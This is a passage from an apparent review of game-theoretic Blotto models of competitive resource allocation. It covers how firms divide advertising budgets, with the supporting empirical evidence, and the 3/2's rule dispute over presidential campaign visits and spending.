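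Let p be the first firm's strength in an area and q the second's. The first firm's share of sales there becomes p·a/(p·a + q·b). In equilibrium, the two firms still divide their budgets in the same proportions as each other, but each area's share of the budget is now proportional to

S·p·q/(A·p + B·q)².

This is the same as multiplying the area's potential by the two firms' resulting shares of its sales. The product of the shares is largest when they are equal, at ½ × ½ = 0.25. When one firm outsells the other by three to one, the product falls to ¾ × ¼ = 0.1875. Both firms should therefore favour areas where they are evenly matched.

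In a simple example, two firms with equal budgets compete in two areas of equal potential. In the first area, both have a strength of 1. In the second, one firm has a strength of 3 and the other 1. The weights are 0.25 and 0.1875, so each firm spends about 57% of its budget in the first area and 43% in the second. The stronger firm then makes 62.5% of all sales. If it alone ignored the formula and split its budget evenly, it would still make 62.2%. Such a small loss could go unnoticed for years, so it is doubtful that market pressure alone would lead firms to the formula.

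When budgets differ, the firms are most evenly matched in areas where the poorer firm has the stronger product. Suppose one firm has twice the other's budget, and there are two equal areas. The poorer firm's product is three times as strong in the first, and the richer firm's is three times as strong in the second. Both firms should spend about 66% of their budgets in the first area, where the poorer firm's stronger product roughly offsets its smaller budget, and 34% in the second, where the richer firm has both advantages.

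Uchiyama remarks that advertisers had long favoured evenly matched markets from experience, but gives no spending figures to support this.

### Dividing a budget over time

The same mathematics applies when the "areas" are days or months, but people's memory of advertisements complicates it. *The I Days of Christmas* (1968) models two firms in the weeks before Christmas. Sales are highest in the last days, but earlier advertising can influence sales on more days. In equilibrium, both firms divide their budgets across the days in the same proportions, even if one budget is larger.

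Kawara (1982), in *Optimal Allocation of the Advertising Expenditures in Consideration of the Carry-Over Effect*, assumes that a fraction r of advertising's effect survives from each period to the next. Sales in a period then depend on each firm's current advertising plus what remains from earlier periods. The table applies Kawara's solution to an example from the 1986 article, with five periods.

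| Share of budget (%) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sales potential* | *10* | *20* | *10* | *20* | *20* |
| No carry-over | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| A quarter survives | 16.7 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 29.2 | 16.7 |
| Half survives | 25 | 37.5 | 0 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Seven eighths or more survives | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When advertising has strong carry-over, the firms spend nothing in some periods even though none of them is randomising. Gaps in a brand's advertising calendar are therefore poor evidence for the highest-spender rule.

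### Budgets, costs and connected customers

Friedman's model takes the budget as given. Shane (1977), in *Mathematical Models for Economic and Political Advertising Campaigns*, also asks how large it should be. The paper solves four problems for two competitors: what total budget is most profitable, how to divide it across a differentiated market, how a candidate should divide a budget to win the most expected votes, and how a candidate should time spending before election day. Shane then compared the model with data from election campaigns and reported a "very high correlation" between predicted and actual behaviour.

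That test used candidates, so it provides little evidence about firms. Even for candidates the evidence is weak, because a high correlation does little to distinguish one allocation rule from another. A stronger test would have compared the model's errors with those of a simple alternative, such as spending in proportion to population.

Kaźmierowski (2025), in *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, adds costs to the highest-spender game. Players pay to acquire resources and may also pay to assign them to a particular market. The motivating examples are Tesla and Volkswagen expanding production capacity in several national markets, and drug companies dividing research capacity among diseases. Kaźmierowski shows that the game is equivalent to one with fixed budgets and one extra battlefield, which receives whatever a player decides not to use, so existing algorithms for Blotto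 games can solve it.

A small example in the paper shows how much this can loosen the predictions. Two players can each buy up to two units, at a cost of 1 per unit, to use on two battlefields. Winning a battlefield is worth 1, a tie is worth 0 and a loss is worth −1. Putting one unit on a battlefield improves the result there by exactly the cost of the unit, whether the rival has put zero or one unit there. Buying nothing, buying one unit and putting one unit on each battlefield are therefore all equilibrium strategies. If both players buy nothing, each ends with 0. If both put one unit on each battlefield, every contest is still a tie, but each player ends with −2. The theory is therefore consistent both with no spending and with maximum spending that gains neither player anything.

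Products or customers may also be connected. *Advertising Expenditures in Coupled Markets* (1965) considers two companies that each sell two products, such as a cheap and an expensive car, where advertising one affects sales of the other. In Jiao and Xu's *Competition for networked agents in the lottery Blotto game* (2020), the battlefields are individual consumers who use a product more when their friends do. Advertising determines which firm supplies a consumer but not how much the consumer uses. The firms spend on each consumer in proportion to how much that person uses, which depends on their position in the network of friends.

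Suppose that Ann knows Bob and Carol, who don't know each other, and that each person consumes an extra half unit for every unit a friend consumes. Ann then consumes 4 units and the others 3 each, so both firms spend 40% of their budgets on Ann and 30% on each of the others. This is still Friedman's proportional rule, but the network determines the sales potentials. *Multimarket Value Creation and Competition*, published in *Marketing Science*, also builds on this literature and cites both Friedman and Borel.

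A fixed budget may not be a good commitment for a firm. Pazgal and Miller (2007) compare firms that commit to an advertising budget with firms that commit to a sales target. The sales target is the better choice when advertising mainly takes customers from a rival in a market of fixed size, as in Friedman's model. This is probably because a firm determined to reach its target will answer a rival's campaign with more advertising of its own, so the rival has less to gain from starting one.

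### How firms say they set their budgets

Few firms seem to use any such model. Saruyama (1994), in *X社の広告予算に対する提案* ("A proposal for Company X's advertising budget"), reports a survey of large Japanese advertisers that the Nikkei Advertising Research Institute carried out in early 1994. Firms could evidently name several methods:

- 57.3% looked at trends in sales or profits.
- 40.7% multiplied the previous period's advertising budget by some ratio.
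- 35.2% took a percentage of expected sales or profits.
- 33.0% responded to requests from divisions or product managers.
- 10.2% followed their competitors' advertising.
- 6.9% used a budgeting model.
- 4.4% set a target, such as a level of brand awareness, and budgeted for it.

Surveys like this may understate the use of crude rules, since managers like to appear sophisticated. Kolsarici, Vakratsas and Naik (2020), in *The Anatomy of the Advertising Budget Decision*, therefore estimated the rules from what eight brands of hybrid cars, beer and yogurt actually spent. They divided each budget into four parts: a stable baseline, a percentage of sales, an adjustment towards competitors' spending, and an experimental part that grows when the firm is less certain how well its advertising works. They found the experimental part in all eight brands, and evidence of both rules of thumb (following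 sales and following competitors).

Brands that match their competitors' advertising usually set their share of all advertising equal to their share of the market. Friedman's proportional rule instead concerns how one firm divides its money among areas, and has no bearing on whether a large brand should outspend a small one. Kolsarici and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis by Naik, Prasad and Sethi of competition over time, in which each brand's equilibrium spending is proportional to its rivals' combined market share. If three brands have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, they should account for 25%, 35% and 40% of the advertising. Matching advertising share to market share would reverse that order, so a brand that does this departs from equilibrium in that model.

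These studies mostly concern the total budget, and there is much less evidence on how firms divide it among areas. *How Ads for Big Brands Could Benefit Rivals Instead*, a strategy+business article, describes one exception, a study of monthly beer advertising and sales in 46 American metropolitan areas between 2007 and 2011. Consumption varied greatly between areas and seasons, and advertising varied with it. This is equally consistent with Friedman's rule and with firms spending a fixed percentage of sales on advertising.

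Much television advertising is not allocated by local market. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) covers 288 established American brands of packaged goods, including food and drink, between 2010 and 2014. The median brand spent 51% of its television budget on cable, 35% on national networks and only 3.7% on commercials bought for local markets. A national commercial reaches viewers wherever they live, so a brand's advertising can end up roughly proportional to population even if nobody chose an amount for each area.

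### Do brands respond to their rivals?

Steenkamp, Nijs and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive reactions to advertising and promotion attacks*, studied over 400 consumer product categories over four years. They found that brands most often did not respond to a rival's advertising, whereas a brand playing a Blotto game should take its competitors into account. Brands that did respond usually answered advertising with advertising, but often chose marketing tools that had little effect on their own sales. In a 2002 version of the research, Steenkamp and colleagues found that an advertising or price campaign generally left competitors' sales unchanged, especially in the long run. They attributed this mainly to consumer behaviour rather than to skilful defence by the competitors.

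Gijsenberg and Nijs (2019), in *Advertising spending patterns and competitor impact*, examined weekly spending by 370 British brands in 71 categories from 2002 to 2005. On average, a brand advertised in 41.5% of weeks and spent about £94,000 in each of them. After allowing for many other influences, they found that brands advertised at the same time as competitors more often than they avoided them, but that competition played a fairly small part in their decisions. Some of the managers they consulted wanted to advertise before a rival did, some wanted to meet an attack directly, and others thought competitors hardly mattered.

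Brands seem to respond more to competitors' advertising when the economy contracts. *Brand Advertising Competition Across Economic Cycles* (Özturan, Deleersnyder and Özsomer, 2024) followed 105 brands on Spanish television from 2001 to 2010, in four-week periods. During expansions, brands advertised in 33.0% of the periods after a competitor had done so, almost the same as their average of 32.9% over all periods, so a rival's campaign made no visible difference. During contractions, the figure rose to 40.6%, although advertising was less common overall. The average response, measured by audience size and number of exposures, also grew by 19%.

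Özturan and colleagues had expected weaker responses in bad times, because budgets shrink. They suggest that brands might instead respond more often because growth no longer makes up for customers lost to a rival, television stations have more available airtime, and contracts are easier to renegotiate. In good times, firms usually fix their monthly spending in a yearly plan and find it expensive to change it often. Friedman's assumption that both sides commit their budgets without seeing the other's choice may therefore be reasonable for a growing economy and less so for a recession.

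People do respond to rivals in experiments that make the competition explicit. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Role of Information in Setting Advertising Budgets*, Corfman and Lehmann asked subjects to set budgets when each firm gains by advertising heavily but both would profit from restraint. The subjects were generally competitive and considered their opponent's last move and likely next one. This is much harder for a brand manager with a yearly plan, many competitors and noisy sales figures.

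### What television advertising does to sales

Friedman's model predicts that if two firms spend equally and one raises its advertising by 1%, its sales will rise by about 0.5% and its rival's will fall by about 0.5%. Shapiro and colleagues measured these percentages, called elasticities, for their 288 brands.

The main difficulty is that firms advertise more where and when people are already buying. To deal with this, Shapiro and colleagues compared sales in the same stores over time, allowing for seasons and national trends. Firms can't control exactly when and where airtime becomes available, so some of the remaining variation in advertising is close to random, and the comparison relies on that variation. As a check, they compared stores on either side of the borders between television markets, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising. Both methods gave nearly the same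 results.

The median brand's elasticity was 0.014, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The median effect of the top competitor's advertising was 0.003, but some brands gained from a rival's commercials and others lost. Commercials can bring new customers to a product category, which may offset the sales they take from a competitor.

An elasticity of 0.014 is about 3% of what the lottery rule implies for equal spenders. The rule could still hold if advertising can influence only about 3% of sales, because Friedman's sales potential covers only those sales. A firm would still be right to divide its budget in proportion to potential, but it would need to find out where the undecided customers lived. Total sales would be a good guide only if every area had the same percentage of undecided customers.

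Advertising on this scale is hard to justify by its effect on sales. If a brand earns 30 cents on each dollar of sales, an elasticity of 0.5 would justify spending 15% of sales on advertising, and one of 0.014 would justify about 0.4%. The median brand spent 2.8% on television alone. At a 30% profit margin, Shapiro and colleagues estimate that a typical week's advertising lost the median brand 88 cents of every dollar spent. Compared with no advertising, the complete schedule made money for only about a third of the brands, though for many brands the estimate is too imprecise to tell a gain from a loss.

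Shapiro and colleagues calculated that most of these brands could have raised their profits by advertising less, even if their competitors' advertising stayed the same. Profit-maximising firms in equilibrium would have no such opportunity, so this doesn't look like an arms race in which neither side dares to cut its budget. They think it more likely that managers overestimate what advertising achieves, or fear for their careers if somebody shows that it doesn't pay. They also allow that some brands may advertise for reasons other than sales.

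### Strategy or rule of thumb?

Under the lottery rule, a lack of response to competitors is not strong evidence against strategic play, because responding may gain a firm very little. Suppose two firms with budgets of 100 each spend 50 in each of two equal areas, and one of them changes to 80 and 20. The other's best reply is to spend about 53 and 47, which gives it 55.0% of total sales. If it keeps its even split, it gets 54.9%. Steenkamp and colleagues find that passive behaviour is often sound, which roughly matches the best policy in Friedman's model.

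A better test uses areas where a firm's sales are not proportional to total potential. If two areas have equal potential, and two firms have equal budgets and each is three times as strong as the other in its home area, both should spend 50% in each area under Uchiyama's formula. A firm that budgets a fixed percentage of its own sales would instead spend 75% at home, where it makes three quarters of its sales, and 25% away.

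If both firms kept to that percentage, the gap would widen, with each firm's home share rising from 75% to 90% after one round of budgeting and to 96% after the next. The lottery rule and two simple budgeting habits would together leave each firm almost alone in its own territory, but an observer might wrongly conclude that the larger advertiser wins a market outright.

No large study of brands has made this comparison area by area, but the other evidence favours the rule of thumb. Firms report looking at their own sales far more often than at competitors, and only about 7% of the large Japanese advertisers used a budgeting model. The American data also suggest fairly simple targeting. Shapiro and colleagues found a median elasticity of 0.030 when they ignored differences between stores and seasons, but 0.015 when they allowed for them, which suggests that firms advertise more in places and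 seasons with predictably high sales. Further adjustments for national trends changed the estimate little, so there was little sign that firms react to short-lived changes in demand. Near-proportional budgets are therefore probably a by-product of national airtime and percentage-of-sales budgeting, although they are close to what Friedman's model recommends.

There is even less support for the highest-spender rule in these markets. In the family of winning rules xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ), an elasticity of 0.014 between equal spenders corresponds to r of about 0.03, far below the lottery rule's 1. A brand that spent twice as much as its rival on television advertising would then get 50.5% of their combined sales. In Friedman's own time, Shull (1958) found through interviews and a questionnaire for *The Advertising Appropriation in the Rubber Tire Industry* that tyre makers considered advertising important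 but expected sales to rise less than in proportion to it.

These figures come from established packaged goods, and Shapiro and colleagues warn that they may not apply to new products, which people have to hear about before they can buy. For the brands in these studies, the closest parallel to a Blotto battlefield is the last-minute market for television airtime, where one advertiser can outbid another, as Özturan and colleagues note. The higher bidder gets the whole slot, although viewers can still buy the other brand.

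## The 3/2's rule for presidential campaigns and the dispute over it (1974–1989)

Friedman's advice to advertisers would also suit presidential candidates if the national popular vote decided the election. An undecided voter would be worth the same in every state, so candidates would do best to divide their campaign days in proportion to each state's number of undecided voters. But the Electoral College is mostly winner-take-all by state. Brams and Davis (1974), in *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning*, therefore concluded that candidates should roughly follow the 3/2's rule, under which a state with four times the electoral votes of another gets eight times the campaign time.

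Congress had recently debated replacing the Electoral College with a direct popular vote, and Brams and Davis used their result to support this change. They calculated that the Electoral College made voters in the largest states up to three times as attractive to campaigners as voters in the smallest.

### Why extra effort pays more in large states

The model applies the lottery rule to each undecided voter rather than to the state as a whole. If the candidates spend r and d days in a state, each undecided voter there independently chooses the first candidate with probability r/(r + d). The model assumes that committed voters split evenly in every state, so the candidate who wins more of the undecided voters carries the state. Both candidates have the same number of days and try to maximise their expected electoral votes (the sum objective).

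Because voters decide independently, a small advantage with each undecided voter becomes a large advantage in a state with many of them. A candidate with a 52% chance of winning each undecided voter has a 79% chance of carrying a state with 400 of them, and a 98% chance of carrying one with 2,500.

The 3/2's rule follows from working out what one more day is worth when both candidates spend r days in a state with n undecided voters and v electoral votes:

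1. Each undecided voter is equally likely to choose either candidate. One more day raises a candidate's chance with each voter by about 1/(4r).
2. That adds n/(4r) votes on average.
3. An extra vote changes the result only if the other voters split evenly. For large n, the probability of an even split is about √(2/(πn)), which is 8% for 100 voters and 0.8% for 10,000.
4. Multiplying the extra votes by this probability gives the increase in the chance of carrying the state, √(2n/π)/(4r). With a hundred times as many voters, each vote is a tenth as likely to be decisive, but the same persuasion wins a hundred times as many votes. The effect is therefore ten times as large, so it grows with the square root of n.
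5. The state is worth v electoral votes, so the extra day gains v·√(2n/π)/(4r) electoral votes on average.
6. At the best allocation, an extra day is worth the same in every state, which requires r to be proportional to v·√n. If undecided voters are proportional to electoral votes, r is proportional to v·√v, or v to the power 3/2.

Suppose three states have 4, 9 and 25 electoral votes, and each candidate has 160 days to campaign. The 3/2 powers of the electoral votes are 8, 27 and 125. These add up to 160, so they are also the number of days each state gets under the 3/2's rule. Proportional allocation would give about 17, 38 and 105 days. The 3/2's rule gives the smallest state two days per electoral vote and the largest five.

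The simple formula requires equal budgets. Brams and Davis note that it becomes more complicated if one candidate has more to spend and both divide their time in the same proportions.

### How conceding a state beats the rule

Brams and Davis recognised that their solution is stable only against small changes. Suppose the three states in the example have 400, 900 and 2,500 undecided voters, and one candidate follows the rule. The other can expect 19 of the 38 electoral votes by doing the same. Moving a tenth of a day from the smallest state to the largest would lower this figure very slightly. Moving a whole day would raise it by about a third of an electoral vote, and moving all eight of the smallest state's days would raise it by nine, to 28.

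A candidate who concedes the smallest state loses two electoral votes on average, having had an even chance of winning its four. But spending eight more days in the largest state raises the chance of carrying it from 50% to 94%, an average gain of 11 electoral votes. The more undecided voters there are, the smaller the changes the rule can withstand. With as many undecided voters as a real state has, the rule would withstand only minute adjustments in the model.

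Conceding a state is also risky. A rival who learned of the new plan of 0, 27 and 133 days could spend one day in the smallest state, none in the middle one and 159 in the largest, and would almost certainly win 29 of the 38 electoral votes. *Electing the President*, a chapter of teaching notes for a mathematics course, makes the same point about conceding states too early. It contrasts the 3/2's rule with proportional allocation, which is stable against large changes as well as small ones when candidates want to maximise their popular vote.

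The lottery rule usually removes the need to randomise, but here it applies to individual voters, and the winner-take-all rule in each state restores much of that need. Morales and Thraves (2020), in *On the Resource Allocation for Political Campaigns*, also found no pure-strategy equilibrium in their model of the Electoral College, which assumes a different response of votes to campaigning. The 3/2's rule is thus a much weaker prediction than an equilibrium. When Valles and Beaglehole (2024), in *Fast, optimal, and dynamic electoral campaign budgeting by a generalized Colonel Blotto*, computed optimal play directly, they typically found allocations closer to proportional.

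Candidates might still follow the rule if they watch each other closely and make only small adjustments. Testing whether they do requires campaign records.

### Campaign appearances from 1960 to 1972

Brams and Davis tested the rule by counting where candidates appeared in the four elections from 1960 to 1972, combining the appearances of each ticket's presidential and vice-presidential candidates. They reported that the rule explained these allocations quite well. However, correlations barely distinguish the rule from proportional allocation, so this is weak evidence that the major parties followed it.

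The exception was George Wallace, who ran in 1968 for the American Independent Party and won 14% of the popular vote. His ticket's appearances had a correlation of 0.84 with the 3/2's rule and 0.87 with proportional allocation. Brams and Davis doubted that this meant much, since Wallace and his running mate, Curtis LeMay, did not campaign in nearly a third of the states. The model also assumes two candidates with equal resources, and neither assumption held for Wallace's campaign.

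Evidence from the major parties on whether candidates abandon states is mixed. The Democrats reportedly wrote off 24 states in 1968, but according to Brams and Davis's data, at least one member of the ticket appeared in more than half of them. Brief visits may have taken few resources, or the campaign may have wanted to avoid offending its supporters in those states.

The number of appearances also varied widely. Richard Nixon made 228 in 1960, 140 in 1968 and only 18 as the sitting president in 1972. He favoured large states disproportionately in all three elections. But with 18 appearances in 1972, he could not have visited all fifty states under any rule, and the smallest were the natural ones to leave out.

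Appearances are also difficult to use as a measure of persuasion. Fewer than 6% of Americans saw any of the presidential candidates in person in 1968, so most of a visit's effect must have come through news coverage, some of which reached voters in other states.

### Size or closeness?

A year later, Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975) argued in *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College* that much of the support for the rule was coincidental. Candidates prefer close states, and large states tended to be closer in the elections studied. A candidate could therefore appear to follow the rule without giving large states any special weight.

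Suppose a candidate allocates time in proportion to electoral votes, but doubles it in close states. If a state with 25 votes is close and one with 4 is not, the large state gets 50 units of time for every 4 in the small one. Someone who compared time only with electoral votes would conclude that the candidate was allocating time in proportion to electoral votes raised to the power 1.38.

Colantoni and colleagues estimated this power, the concentration exponent, instead of relying on correlations. Their basic model was

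R = a·Vᵇ·u,

where R is the resources that a state receives, V is its electoral votes, a is a constant and u stands for everything else. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope b, the concentration exponent. An exponent of 1 means proportional allocation, and the 3/2's rule predicts 1.5.

For the 1960 election, the estimated exponents were 1.37 for the Democratic ticket and 1.56 for the Republican one. *Resource Allocation In a Presidential Campaign* (Bartels, 1985) reports an average of 1.56 for both parties in 1960 and 1968, with an average standard error of 0.17. Before any adjustment for closeness, these estimates agree with the 3/2's rule and are well above the proportional value of 1.

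The method can't directly include states that a candidate never visits, because zero has no logarithm. Colantoni and colleagues replaced these zeros with a quarter of a trip. The choice of replacement value made little difference in 1960 and 1964, when candidates visited almost every state, but more in 1968 and 1972. For the Democratic ticket of 1972, the exponent was 1.72 if a missing visit counted as a tenth of a trip and 1.24 if it counted as half a trip, so this arbitrary choice could put the estimate above or below the 1.5 predicted by the 3/2's rule.

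Colantoni and colleagues added each state's winning margin to the regression to separate the effect of size from that of closeness. They used Brams and Davis's counts of trips and the political scientist Stanley Kelley's estimates of the time candidates spent in each state. They concluded that closeness accounted for much of the apparent support for the 3/2's rule, but that large states still received more than a proportional share in the two competitive elections, 1960 and 1968.

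Colantoni and colleagues gave two explanations for this remaining bias: candidates cannot make a fraction of a trip, and they do not plan the whole campaign at once. Suppose a candidate makes four trips a week to the three states in the earlier example and wants to divide them in proportion to electoral votes. The ideal numbers are 0.4, 0.9 and 2.6, so the candidate rounds them to 0, 1 and 3. After ten weeks, the smallest state has had no visits, although a proportional plan for the whole campaign would have given it four.

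They had some evidence for this from Kelley's data. When they analysed the first five weeks and the last three weeks of campaigns separately, the exponents were always lower than for the whole campaign. All but one lay between 0.76 and 1.22, and none of these differed significantly from 1. The exception was Lyndon Johnson's exponent of 0.39 in 1964. But this comparison left out the states that candidates didn't visit, and Colantoni and colleagues considered the assumption behind it tenuous. If candidates skip mostly small states, leaving those states out removes some of the bias the test is meant to detect.

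They attribute the bias mainly to states awarding their electoral votes as a block, which makes extra votes useless in a safe state, and less to the unequal numbers of electoral votes. A candidate who followed a proportional rule, adjusted for closeness and applied week by week, could produce much the same record as one who followed the 3/2's rule.

### What makes a large state close

Brams and Davis replied in *Comment on "Campaign Resource Allocations under the Electoral College"* (1975) that their model already takes closeness into account. Even when committed voters split evenly everywhere, the undecided voters' choices average out more in large states, so the winning margin there tends to be a smaller percentage of the vote. The same averaging makes a small gain in support more likely to change the result in a large state. Controlling for the margin would therefore remove part of the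 effect that the rule is supposed to explain.

They also defended the model's simplicity, saying they "shudder at the complexity and ad hoc quality" of their critics' method for estimating competitiveness. They acknowledged assuming an even split of committed voters in every state. Their original article had suggested how to relax this assumption, but the results were then no longer simple.

The reply is right that if size causes closeness, a regression that includes both cannot show whether candidates are responding to size or to closeness. But Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook answered in *Rejoinder to 'Comment' by S. J. Brams and M. D. Davis* (1975) that the model also predicts how large the margins should be, and that this prediction needs testing too. In 1960 and 1968, margins were larger and more variable in states with fewer than nine electoral votes, as Brams and Davis would expect,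 but some other process could have caused that.

The model's predicted margins are far too small. If a million undecided voters choose independently with even chances, the standard deviation of the winning margin is 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total. If some voters are already committed and split evenly, the margin is smaller still. Real states' results are much less predictable. Strömberg (2001), whose later model allows for statewide and national swings in opinion, found in *The Electoral College and Presidential Resource Allocation* that forecasts made in September missed states' results by an average of 3.0%.

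Swings of this size undermine the square root in the 3/2's rule. Suppose a swing affects all of a state's voters together, with a standard deviation of five percentage points in large and small states alike. A candidate who gains one point of support in an evenly divided state then becomes about eight percentage points more likely to carry it, whatever the state's size. If campaigning still affects individual voters in the same way, the value of an extra day is proportional to v/r instead of v·√n/r, and the candidate should allocate time in proportion to electoral votes.

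Scientific American's *The Funky Math of the Electoral College* reports a related objection from Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist. His research found that real votes follow a different pattern from the one Brams's analysis predicts, and he thinks the theory of a large-state bias has no empirical backing. An exponent above 1 in the campaign records is therefore evidence of how candidates behaved, but it doesn't necessarily support the reason Brams and Davis gave.

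### Carter's trips, advertising and staff

The 1974 article also set out optimal allocations for the 1976 and 1980 elections, so its predictions could be tested against the next campaign. Earlier studies had relied almost entirely on campaign appearances, but Bartels obtained records of four kinds of resources from Jimmy Carter's 1976 campaign: trips, television and radio advertising, money for state organisations, and the number of staff in each state. The campaign measured trips in points, counting seven for a visit by Carter and five for one by his running mate, Walter Mondale.

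Bartels estimated the concentration exponent for each resource, then added controls for each state's competitiveness, its urban density, whether it was in the South and how well Carter had done there in the primaries.

| Resource in Carter's 1976 campaign | Exponent | Standard error | Exponent with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign trips | 1.64 | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| Television and radio advertising | 1.70 | 0.07 | 1.45 |
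| Funds for state organisations | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| State campaign staff | 1.13 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

California had 15 times as many electoral votes as Wyoming, so the 3/2's rule would have given it 58 times as much of every resource. It received 160 times as much advertising money, but only 31 times as much money for its state organisation and 19 times as many staff.

Bartels explained the difference by distinguishing instrumental from ornamental spending. Instrumental spending is meant to win votes directly in the state that receives it. Ornamental spending keeps supporters and party workers happy, maintains traditions or improves the campaign's public image. It can still help a candidate win, but a model of how spending sways a state's voters can't be used to decide where it should go.

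Advertising and candidates' time were mostly instrumental. A few strategists at national headquarters in Atlanta controlled both. Headquarters sent the advertising money through an agency to broadcasters, and local officials knew little about where it was going and had little influence over it. Headquarters also set the budgets for state organisations, but the coordinators who received and spent that money were part of the campaign and had ample opportunity to ask for more, because they were in regular contact with the people who allocated it.

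The campaigns' response to a shortage of money supports this account. New spending limits left Carter with about half the funds George McGovern had in 1972, and Gerald Ford with about a third of Nixon's. Yet Carter spent $10.3 million on advertising, not far below McGovern's $12 million, and Ford spent $12.4 million, more than Nixon's $10 million. Both campaigns instead cut spending on local headquarters, leaflets and bumper stickers, which suggests they considered these less useful for winning votes.

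The two kinds of spending are not always easy to tell apart. Ford's strategists had given up on winning Black voters, but they bought a few advertisements on Black radio stations so that journalists couldn't report that they had. In a Blotto model these advertisements would count as an attempt to win votes.

The low exponents may also reflect the few people every state needs to run an office. If the campaign had placed three staff in each state and distributed the rest by the 3/2's rule, with California's total at its actual 56, California would have had about 14 times as many staff as Wyoming, which is close to proportional allocation. Bartels's figures show that the campaign allocated different resources differently, but they can't show how much of the staffing was ornamental and how much was a necessary minimum.

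For trips, the range within two standard errors of the estimate is 1.28 to 2.00, which excludes proportional allocation but not the 3/2's rule. The advertising estimate is much more precise, and its range of 1.56 to 1.84 lies slightly above the 3/2's rule. The controls lower the advertising estimate to 1.45, although Bartels points out that whether to control for competitiveness was still in dispute.

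Size was not the only thing that mattered. Ohio, with 25 electoral votes, received 143 points' worth of trips, more than California received with 45. Carter and Mondale skipped ten states and the District of Columbia, all of which except Kentucky had six electoral votes or fewer. Every state got some advertising. Campaigns can buy advertising in very small amounts, so advertising avoids the rounding problem that Colantoni and colleagues saw in trips. Its high exponent therefore counts against rounding as the only explanation for the bias, at least for this campaign.

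### Winning a majority

Bartels thought that the model in Lake's *A New Campaign Resource Allocation Model* (1979) fitted Carter's trips and advertising better than the 3/2's rule. Lake replaced the sum objective with the majority objective, so that candidates maximise their chance of winning the election. If the candidates have equal budgets, it is then locally optimal to allocate resources according to voters' power as measured by the Banzhaf index, which is the probability that a voter decides the election if everyone else votes at random.

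In the Electoral College, a vote decides the election only if the other voters in the state split evenly and the state's electoral votes then decide the national result. Summing the probability of this over a state's n voters gives an amount proportional to √n times the probability that the state is decisive. Brams and Davis's rule instead multiplies √n by the state's number of electoral votes.

The earlier example of five battlefields worth 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 shows the difference. The large state has three times the value of a small one, but is seven times as likely to decide the election. If undecided voters are proportional to value, the large state gets the following share of each candidate's budget:

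- 43% under proportional allocation.
- 57% under the 3/2's rule.
- 75% under Lake's model.

Bartels calculated that, for the actual Electoral College, Lake's model closely matches an exponent of 1.72. Carter's exponents, 1.64 for trips and 1.70 for advertising, are both close to this. But the trips figure is equally compatible with the 3/2's rule, and both figures fall considerably when Bartels adds the controls. Lake's model also still assumes that voters choose independently, so its square root is open to the same objection. One campaign's advertising budget is modest evidence for preferring the majority objective, particularly since closeness could raise the exponent under either model.

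*Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources* (Snyder, 1989) compared the two objectives for parties competing for legislative seats. Morales and Thraves point out that Snyder, unlike Brams and Davis, treats spending as a cost instead of fixing the budget. The objective can therefore change both total spending and where it goes.

Kovenock and Roberson consider a simple case with equal parties, an odd number of equally valuable districts and the lottery rule in each district. In a pure-strategy equilibrium under the majority objective, each party spends an amount in each district equal to a quarter of the value of a majority, multiplied by the probability that the other districts split evenly, which makes the district pivotal.

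With five districts, this probability is 6/16, so if a majority is worth 100, each party spends 9.4 in every district and 47 in total. If the parties instead valued each seat at 20, they would spend 5 in every district and 25 in total, about half as much.

With seven districts, the same formula would have each party spend about 55 for an even chance of a prize worth 100. Both would lose money on average and do better by spending nothing. Klumpp and Polborn later showed that no pure-strategy equilibrium exists for seven or more districts in this case.

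When one party has an advantage, the choice of objective affects where parties spend. According to Strömberg, Snyder found that under the majority objective, parties spend more in the stronger party's safe districts than in the weaker party's.

A five-district example shows why. The stronger party has a 90% chance of winning each of two safe districts, the weaker party has a 90% chance in one, and the other two are even. Each of the stronger party's safe districts has a 45.5% chance of deciding the majority, because that is how often the other four split evenly. For the weaker party's safe district, the chance is 29.5%. The stronger party usually needs both of its safe districts to win a majority, but if it is doing well enough to capture its rival's, it probably has a majority already. The weaker party has the same reason to attack the stronger party's safe districts and neglect its own.

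A party that only wanted more seats would treat the two kinds of safe district the same, provided that spending was equally effective in both. Comparing spending in the two therefore tests the party's objective more cleanly than the concentration exponent does, because all the districts have the same value. The same logic suggests that a presidential candidate who is ahead should defend large states that lean their way, whereas the 3/2's rule treats all states of the same size alike.

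By 1989, researchers had good evidence that presidential candidates gave large states more than a proportional share of their time in competitive elections, and that at least one campaign had done the same with its advertising. They had not established how much of this was due to the states' size rather than the closeness of their races. Colantoni and colleagues had measured closeness by the final result, which candidates could not know when planning their visits and which those visits might have changed. They recognised the second problem but thought the data too crude to solve it. To separate the effects of size and closeness, researchers needed estimates of how close each state looked while the campaigns were still deciding where to go.

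## Campaign promises and targeted spending as Blotto strategies (1993–2018)

A separate line of work applies the Blotto game to campaign promises, which candidates use alongside visits and advertising. The election winner will control a public budget, and both candidates announce beforehand how they would divide it among the voters. Each voter is treated as a battlefield, won by the candidate who offers that voter more.

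The highest-spender rule is more natural here than in advertising. A voter who cares only about money and has firm offers of $1,000 and $1,010 has no reason to choose the smaller one, whereas a brand that advertises slightly more than its rival doesn't win every customer in a city, because people also have habits and tastes. The fixed budget is also plausible, because candidates spend nothing on their promises during the campaign and so have no reason to promise less than the whole budget. The assumption about voters is doubtful, since they may prefer one party for other reasons or not believe what either candidate says.

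### Why identical voters get different offers

In *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, Myerson (1993) assumed that all voters are identical and that each candidate's budget allows an average of one unit per voter. Each candidate chooses a probability distribution with a mean of 1 and no negative values, then draws each voter's offer from it independently. With two candidates, this is a General Lotto game with equal budgets and one battlefield per voter.

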